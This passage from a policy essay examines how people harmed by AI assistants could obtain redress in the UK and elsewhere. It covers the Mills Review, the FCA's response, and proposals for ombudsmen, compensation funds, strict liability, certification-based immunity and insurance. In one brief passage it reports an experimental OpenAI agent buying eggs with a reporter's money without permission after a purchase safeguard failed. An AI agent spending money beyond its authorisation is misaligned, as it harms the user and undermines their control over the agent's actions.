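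The objection is that advisers and chatbots mostly serve different people. Most adults get no regulated advice, and few of them would have hired an adviser if they had not used ChatGPT. Mills found no sign of technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. Lighter rules for advisers would also narrow the gap between advisers and chatbots. Authorised firms can already offer targeted support, which means recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, and Mills thinks the FCA might eventually let them use AI to make these recommendations more individual.

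But lighter advice rules would remove the £90 only if advisers' clients gave up their right to compensation. AI companies are also changing how they make money. Mills points to referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, in which an assistant steers users towards particular companies. A provider that earns a commission whenever its assistant sends somebody to a fund platform is in much the same business as a broker. The complaint about unfair competition is strong against that provider but weak against one that earns nothing from its users' pensions.

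### Whether an ombudsman could cope

The Financial Ombudsman Service has little experience with AI. In its February 2026 evidence to the Mills Review, it reported very few complaints about firms' own use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms now use AI.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, received more than 42,000 complaints in a year and expected 55,000 in 2026, according to Davies's *The ICO is swamped*. Complainants face long waits and inconsistent outcomes. An AI ombudsman could struggle in the same way, as it might attract even more complaints, many about trivial errors.

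The Information Commissioner's Office funds its data protection work mainly through annual fees from organisations that hold personal data, so an extra complaint brings in no extra money. Case fees would give an AI ombudsman more income as complaints rose. Many cases could be decided without knowing how a model works. For example, the tax on a £120,000 withdrawal and the time limit for a tribunal claim are public, and a caseworker can check the assistant's answers against them in an afternoon. Deciding how accurate a careful provider's assistant should be is much harder, but the ombudsman would need to do it only once for each common type of error.

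Even if all four premises are true, they make a reasonable case that some ombudsman should hear complaints about specific wrong answers, but they don't show that it should be the financial ombudsman. A financial ombudsman could not help the woman who missed her tribunal deadline or the woman with the damaged eye. Providers might also respond by refusing to answer questions about money.

### What Mills recommended

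In his review, published on 6 July 2026, Mills mostly treats complaints as a matter for existing bodies to coordinate, and he does not recommend an ombudsman for AI. He suggests that the Financial Ombudsman Service, the compensation fund and two other public bodies consider the effects of AI together, through a forum they already have.

His first priority is the regulatory perimeter. He recommends that the FCA review how people use general-purpose assistants for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and finish within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. Lawyers would consider when a conversation becomes advice and when a free chatbot counts as a business giving advice. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or keep its current approach.

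Mills also suggests preparing to use the Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The regime lets the Treasury designate an activity for the FCA to regulate, without requiring everyone who does it to apply for full authorisation. The Treasury has used it for short selling, for example. It could also designate the use of AI to answer consumers' questions about pensions, and the FCA could then require providers to test their answers, keep records and display particular warnings. Providers could keep operating without meeting the FCA's standards for financial advisers.

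In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek direct powers under this regime, so it would not have to wait for the Treasury. He also wants the FCA to have the Competition and Markets Authority's direct consumer protection powers, though these would mainly help users whom a provider had misled about its product.

### Why a wider perimeter is not enough

Moving the perimeter would not by itself give AI users the same protection as an adviser's clients, because separate rules decide who can use the ombudsman and the compensation fund.

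| Change | What the provider must do | Can users go to the ombudsman? | Does the fund protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA keeps its current approach | Nothing new | No | No |
| New guidance treats some answers as regulated advice | Get permission or stop giving those answers | Only about answers given once it has permission | Only for those answers, if the provider was legally liable and failed |
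| A new regulated activity covers AI answers about money | Get permission | If the FCA's complaint rules include the activity | If the fund's rules include it too |
| The Treasury designates the activity | Follow the FCA's rules for it | Not without a further change in the law | Not without a further change in the law |

Customers of e-money companies, which offer app-based accounts without being banks, can complain to the ombudsman, but the compensation fund does not pay them if the company fails. Parliament brought these companies into the ombudsman's scheme by naming them in the legislation, and it could do the same for AI providers.

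The ombudsman's compulsory scheme generally covers business that a firm conducts from a UK establishment. An American company that answers British users from California could therefore remain outside the scheme unless the law required it to open a UK branch or the ombudsman's rules changed.

Nor would a wider perimeter help the man with the pension unless it also covered questions about tax.

### The FCA's response

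The FCA gave its main response on 19 October 2026 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. According to EconoTimes, she said the FCA was including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work. She asked providers of general-purpose assistants for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline.

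EconoTimes does not name the recommendation that the FCA left out. It is probably the last on Mills's list, a public-interest AI service to help people understand and manage their money, because an entirely new service would be the hardest to fit into existing work. No later decision on it appears to be public. Such a service might have given the man with the pension a better answer, but he would still have needed somewhere to complain if it had not.

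Providers could add disclaimers immediately and at little cost. But clearer warnings also give providers a better defence, so users who ignored them could have a weaker legal position than they do now.

Rusu also promised to work with AI companies on a framework for agents that act for customers, covering the agents' identity, their authority and who is accountable for them. That could help the couple whose agent left them uninsured, at least by producing a reliable record of what they had authorised. On the same day the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice that adds no new requirements. The FCA says firms remain responsible for AI they buy from other companies. So if the man had got the same wrong answer from his pension company's chatbot, running on the same model, he could have complained to the ombudsman.

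The FCA seems uneasy about the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice but unwilling to ask for a new one. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported Rusu's view that the boundary is becoming blurred. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate a change in legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with Mills's advice to seek new powers. It also leaves the FCA without an obvious answer to the peers who, Insurance Post reported, had asked it in September whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT.

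Ministers have shown no more enthusiasm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*), though he was talking about the most advanced AI systems, not redress. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, now in the Commons, already rewrites the ombudsman's powers and would be a natural place to extend its remit, but the government is using the Bill to restrain the ombudsman.

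### Calls for a general AI ombudsman

Other proposals would cover AI beyond finance. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended a British AI ombudsman similar to the financial one, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. The institute wanted this included in a data protection bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, in its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, proposed a digital ombudsman for people harmed online, including by AI. It also wanted a separate AI commissioner to deal with the wider market.

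The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI oversight body in September 2026. The body would be "the central point of contact for raising concerns", according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's chair wants people to have avenues of redress, but the powers the announcement lists are those of a regulator.

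Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created an AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have been a senior official helping a minister enforce the law, rather than the independent watchdog the title suggests.

| Proposal | Could it decide a user's complaint? | Who would pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK | Yes, if it followed the financial model | Presumably firms, on the same model |
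| CHOICE, Australia | Yes | The recommendation leaves this open |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, UK | Not among the announced powers, which include codes of practice and sanctions | The announcement leaves this open |
| AI and Data Commissioner, Canada | No | The government, though the bill lapsed in January 2025 |

A body that can punish a provider may not be able to compensate anyone. The European Union's AI Act already lets people complain to a national authority about a breach, but the authority uses the complaint to supervise the market, not to award money. This fits Pi and Proctor's criticism that AI regulation has focused on preventing harm.

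The British proposals also grew largely out of concern about decisions that AI makes about people, such as rejecting a loan application. An ombudsman for these decisions would ask whether the system treated the applicant fairly and whether the firm could explain the result. The man with the pension made his own decision after getting a false answer, so his complaint depends on whether the answer was accurate, whether he relied on it and how much money he lost. One body could handle both kinds of complaint, but Parliament would have to give it the power to do so.

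The committee's fuller report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the companies that use their models, even though those companies are often smaller and less able to prevent harm. If a complaint about a start-up's pension app involved a fault in the underlying model, an ombudsman might need the power to bring the developer into the case, regardless of the contract between the two companies.

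In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI. The government's record on similar requests is discouraging. When an MP asked about a data protection ombudsman in 2025, the minister's reply, *Data Protection* (Murray, 2025), pointed to the ICO's existing duty to investigate complaints, but the ICO cannot order compensation.

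### Who would have to join

An AI ombudsman could cover only providers that volunteer to join, every provider that serves British consumers, or only certain products. The table assumes that the couple pay for their agent and that everyone else uses a free general-purpose assistant.

| Who joins | Pension case | Agent case | Deadline and health cases | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | If the provider joined | If the provider joined | If the provider joined and the scheme covered law and health | Not necessarily |
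| Every provider, as a condition of sale | Yes | Yes | If the scheme covered law and health | Yes |
| Paid tools only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finance-specific tools only | No | No | No | Mostly not |

A voluntary scheme could start soonest. Members could advertise that their users had somewhere to complain, and government departments could refuse to buy from companies that stayed out. These incentives might persuade two or three large providers to join, which would cover many users. But members can leave a voluntary scheme, and a provider would be most tempted to leave just after discovering an expensive mistake.

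Making ombudsman membership a condition of sale has good precedents. English estate agents don't need a licence, but they must belong to an approved redress scheme, and phone and internet companies have a similar obligation. Parliament could require AI providers to join an ombudsman without first deciding whether a chatbot gives financial advice, which would avoid most of the argument about the regulatory perimeter. The requirement would need tougher penalties, however, because the fine of up to £5,000 for an English letting agent that fails to join a scheme would have little effect on a large AI company.

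Limiting the scheme to paid tools would keep it small, but it would exclude most AI users, who may need it more because free models tend to give worse answers.

A scheme for finance-specific tools would change little, because their providers probably need FCA permission already, which normally brings them within the ombudsman's remit. If an app operates without permission, its users need the FCA to enforce existing law.

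A better narrow scheme would cover any provider that earns a commission or referral fee from a user's financial decision, along with any agent that moves money or changes a contract. This would address the strongest complaint about unfair competition. The couple could use the scheme, but the man with the pension could not, because his provider earned nothing when he withdrew his £120,000.

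## Proposals for AI compensation funds, and the alternatives

A compensation fund can pay an injured person directly, whereas an ombudsman needs a company that it can order to pay. European lawmakers were interested in funds for this reason well before ChatGPT, though they were thinking mostly about robots.

### From robots to chatbots

In its resolution *Civil law rules on robotics*, the European Parliament (2017) suggested compulsory insurance for robots, like that for cars, with a fund to pay where no insurance existed. It also asked the European Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund. Each robot would have a registration number so that anyone it injured could look up its fund. This registration system seems hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no single physical body to register.

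In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, gave funds a smaller role, mainly to pay people whose valid claims nobody else could satisfy. A year later the European Parliament asked for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems and opposed using public money to fill gaps in insurance. The Commission then proposed liability rules instead of a fund. No country appears to have created an AI compensation fund since, so the designs below are still only proposals.

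### Guarantee schemes for claims that courts handle badly

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi propose AI guarantee schemes modelled on the funds that protect bank customers. They argue that courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and that some machine-learning systems behave in ways their makers could not predict. A victim might therefore lose in court even if everyone agrees that the system caused the harm. A guarantee scheme would pay in such cases, and also where a lawsuit was too expensive or complicated to be worth bringing. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

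Compensation for unforeseeable harm would not help the man with the pension, because a wrong answer about tax is one of the most predictable things a chatbot can produce, and providers warn users about such mistakes. But he could argue that his £18,000 claim would cost too much to bring, and the woman with the damaged eye could argue the same about hers. This second ground could cover almost any loss of a few thousand pounds. The Erdélyis report a widespread view that guarantee schemes should pay only for substantial losses, but they do not recommend any limits on coverage themselves. The man's chances would therefore depend on whether a legislature set a minimum loss, and how high it was.

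Some lawyers doubt that AI has created the legal gap such a fund is supposed to fill. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as unsettled, because it is difficult to trace harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Even if Herbosch is right about the law, the couple with the burst pipe might find their £6,000 claim too expensive to pursue. The case for a fund is therefore stronger if it is based on the cost of lawsuits rather than on how AI differs from other products.

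### A fund for injuries from high-risk systems

A narrower fund could cover only the AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised mental injury caused by these systems, without proof that the system was defective. The companies that provide the systems would pay into the fund, and distributors would pay for systems from outside the EU. One assessor could decide simple claims using a list of injuries, and a panel of three could decide difficult ones. The fund might then recover money from a company that was legally responsible.

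The man with the pension would get nothing, because financial losses would be left to the ordinary courts. The woman's injury is of a kind that would qualify, but she probably used a kind of AI that isn't covered. The Act's high-risk categories include medical devices and systems for sorting emergency patients, and a general-purpose assistant that answers a question about eyesight may not belong in either. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the Act's more consequential rules for high-risk systems are still to come, so the limits of these categories have had little testing.

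Removing the term "high-risk" would allow her to claim. It would also allow claims from everyone who became ill after asking a chatbot about a symptom, so the fund would still have to separate the effects of the chatbot's answer from those of the illness.

### Public money for supervised experiments

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes that the state compensate people harmed in these trials without requiring proof of fault. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises an experiment helps create the risk, so it should help pay for the harm. The proposal would also relieve small companies, particularly in poorer countries, that could not afford large claims.

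This is a good argument for public money, but it applies only inside the sandbox. The man with the pension might have recovered his £18,000 if he had used a start-up's app during an official trial, but he would get nothing from the scheme if he had used it a week after the trial ended. Neither he nor the woman used an assistant on trial, so the scheme would not cover them. Tran leaves open whether claimants could also sue and how the state would divide the cost with the companies. Tran models the proposal on vaccine injury compensation, but a tax on each dose funds the main American vaccine scheme, which makes it closer to an industry levy than to the proposed public funding.

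### No-fault payments for mistakes by AI agents

The proposal that deals most directly with lost money comes from Iskandar Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission after OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases failed. Under a no-fault scheme, the reporter would not need to show that OpenAI had been careless. The scheme would publish a list of harms, such as unauthorised transactions, and the administrators would check only that a listed harm had occurred.

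Listing the harms that qualify works for the egg purchase because a bank statement proves it happened, and it was wrong because it was made without permission. Bad advice is harder to list. Haykel's examples include false answers, such as the one from Air Canada's chatbot, but a category called "financial loss after AI advice" would pay the disappointed investor his £5,000 whether or not the advice was wrong. If the category were "wrong advice" instead, somebody would have to judge the answer, which would make the scheme much slower.

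Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. The pilot would exclude the man with the pension because he made the withdrawal himself. It would probably also exclude the couple, because they had told their agent to change insurers and the agent carried out the instruction badly. A larger scheme could list both kinds of mistake, as well as injuries such as the woman's.

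Contributions would be difficult to set, since there is little data on how often agents cause losses. Voluntary membership would make this worse, because safer companies could save money by leaving. Suppose three companies cause £1 million, £2 million and £6 million of claims a year, and each pays £3 million into a fund. The safest company saves £2 million by leaving. The other two must then pay £4 million each, so the second company also leaves, and the most dangerous company has to cover its own £6 million of claims. Compulsory membership prevents this, and the Erdélyis favour it, along with higher contributions from riskier companies.

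Haykel points to the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as a model for keeping companies careful. It pays victims when the company responsible cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund could pay the man with the pension in the same way. But it could reclaim the £18,000 only if his provider was legally liable, which is doubtful under current English law. Other companies would have to cover any award the fund could not recover.

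### Harm that crosses borders

A second paper by Tran considers harm that spreads across countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares vaccine schemes, financial rescues and nuclear accidents without proposing a particular fund. The nuclear arrangements are the most detailed. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty covering much of western Europe, victims claim against the operator of the reactor, whoever was at fault. The money comes in layers:

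€700 million from the operator's insurance + €500 million from the state + €300 million from a group of states = €1.5 billion

These are minimum amounts. The imaginary AI scheme's worst year, with 100,000 extra claims, cost £150 million, which the first layer would easily cover. Compensation for wrong answers about pensions would therefore rarely need the public layers. Tran is wary of those layers because most AI is a commercial product, and public backing could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits.

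Directing every claim to one company would help users who don't know whether to blame an app or the model behind it. But an AI app may come from a start-up with little money, whereas a reactor operator is normally a large company. Tran gives the example of a south-east Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives inaccurate health information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

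The table sets out the terms of each design.

| Design | Harm covered | What triggers payment | Who pays | Limit | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guarantee schemes | Any kind, in principle | Unforeseeable harm, or a claim too costly or complex for court | AI companies, according to risk | Left open | Ends if the claimant accepts an award |
| Injury fund tied to the AI Act | Death, physical injury and mental injury | Injury from a high-risk system | Providers or distributors | Full compensation | Remains for money and property; unsettled for injuries |
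| Sandbox scheme | Harm from a supervised trial | Harm from the trial, without proof of fault | The state, perhaps with companies | Left open | Left open |
| No-fault scheme for AI agents | Listed harms, including some losses of money | Proof that a listed harm occurred | Mainly AI companies | Set for each kind of harm | Could remain for serious harm |
| Nuclear-style layers | Cross-border harm, if states agreed on a definition | A qualifying incident, without proof of fault | Insurers, then states | At least €1.5 billion under the nuclear treaty | Only against the designated company |

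Only the guarantee schemes and a broad version of the scheme for agents could compensate someone for an ordinary wrong answer about tax. Either could also cover the damaged eye.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would apply this rule to the developers of the most powerful models. The institute compares building such models to other abnormally dangerous activities, whose risks remain even when people take reasonable care. The developer chooses to take the risk and profits from it, so it should not be able to leave the cost with a victim or a small company that merely used its model.

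Making the developer pay directly for the harm has a clear advantage over a pooled fund, because the developer then gets the full benefit of preventing it. The bill would override liability caps and arbitration clauses, and it would stop developers from using contracts to shift the costs to their business customers. It would also hold developers liable for models they had published for anyone to download, but only for foreseeable catastrophes in the first five years. A fund has more trouble finding someone to charge in that case.

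But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or if one developer's models cause them over twelve months. If the woman with the damaged eye lived in a state with this law, her claim could depend on whether the same developer's models had seriously injured 499 other people that year, and she would have no practical way to find out. The man with the pension could not claim, because an unnecessary tax bill is not damage to property. This would be true even if 100,000 people each lost £18,000, a total of £1.8 billion.

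Both could still bring any other legal claims they had, because the bill preserves those claims, but they would still have to pay to go to court.

Other forms of strict liability have a lower threshold. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk systems in the EU, with a single operator responsible for each system so that victims know whom to pursue. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue) proposes an American law for physical harm, modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and with officials instead of courts deciding claims. One of Logue's reasons is that choosing a safer AI product doesn't lower a user's health insurance premiums. Logue's scheme might help the woman if it covered injuries caused by advice, but it would not help the man, whose loss was purely financial.

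### Immunity in return for certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes reducing developers' liability in exchange for better safety practices. A government would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers that chose to join would undergo yearly audits, and the law would then protect them from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

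Ball's case is strongest for technologies that people use for almost everything. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become as basic as the telephone. Making a developer liable for whatever people do with artificial intelligence would be like making a seller of human intelligence liable for all of human history. Lawsuits also tend to pursue the richest company instead of the one most at fault, and judges and juries with no technical knowledge would end up writing the safety rules.

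Ball adds that lawsuits are wasteful because only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the American vaccine scheme. The 85% figure now looks too high. In 2025 the scheme paid petitioners' lawyers 45 cents for every dollar of compensation, so petitioners received about 69% of the combined total, before counting the government's own costs.

Certification could prevent some harm, whereas a fund pays only afterwards. But Ball's plan would compensate nobody, and it would take a possible claim away from people harmed by somebody else's misuse, such as the victims of a fraud committed with an AI model. It would make little difference to the pension and health cases, because neither user misused the assistant and so the immunity should not block their claims.

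Haykel doubts that the science of testing AI is mature enough to justify immunity. OpenAI had cleared Operator for limited release before Operator bought the eggs, and an audit can go out of date before the certificate expires. Haykel also considers weaker forms of immunity. One would cap the damages a certified company could owe. Another would protect the company from claims by its own users and customers, but not by outsiders, on the grounds that users chose the product. The man with the pension would fare worst under that version, since he was a user and would lose the claim he has now.

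### Making rivals share the bill

Some disasters would cost more than the company responsible could pay. Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the other leading AI companies cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. Suppose a company causes £50 billion of damage and can pay only £20 billion. If a formula rated its three competitors' riskiness at 3, 2 and 1, they would pay £15 billion, £10 billion and £5 billion.

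The design resembles a fund of last resort that collects money only after a failure, but Friedman's main aim is to change how companies behave beforehand. A company that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to watch that competitor and share safety tools with it. Regulators often know less than the companies, so this could work better than another government inspection. America's largest law firms have formed mutual insurers despite competing for the same clients.

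Cooperation of this kind could cause legal trouble. Ball warns that direct information-sharing between AI companies could breach competition law. The arrangement could also run out of money, since a disaster as costly as COVID-19 could bankrupt all the companies at once. Friedman cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Neither the man nor the woman would receive anything under Friedman's plan, because it takes effect only after a catastrophe. It also would not help the customers of a failed pension start-up unless lawmakers lowered the threshold and made large companies liable for small ones. A fund that had collected contributions in advance would suit those customers better.

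### Private insurance

Companies can buy insurance now, without waiting for a new fund. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers such as HSB, part of Munich Re, are introducing policies specifically for AI liability. Professional liability insurance, which accountants and financial advisers buy, could also cover bad AI advice. Unlike a flat levy, an insurance premium can be lower for companies that test their systems well.

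Tran thinks private insurance suits harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and mentions pilot policies that cover false answers from chatbots. The pension case fits well because the man knows what he lost and, with a few years of data, an actuary could estimate how many similar claims to expect.

Other insurers are moving to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that can apply to professional liability policies. A company may therefore not find out that its ordinary insurance excludes its chatbot until a customer makes a claim.

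Insurance also suits rare losses better than frequent ones. The pension app in the levy example had to pay £600,000 in awards every year. An insurer that expected the same claims would charge more than £600,000 a year, because it has its own costs. The app would save money only by giving fewer wrong answers. Insurers have the same reason as reinsurers to limit or refuse cover when several apps share a model.

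The main weakness for users is that liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally responsible. If the man's provider owed him no duty under English law, its insurer owes him nothing, however good the policy. The woman would still have to prove her case, possibly against the insurer's lawyers as well as the provider's.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance with a backup fund, which would compensate customers of uninsured providers. If an uninsured start-up collapsed, a customer could recover £18,000 from the fund. But under the expert group's narrower version of such a fund, he would first have to show that the start-up had owed him the money.
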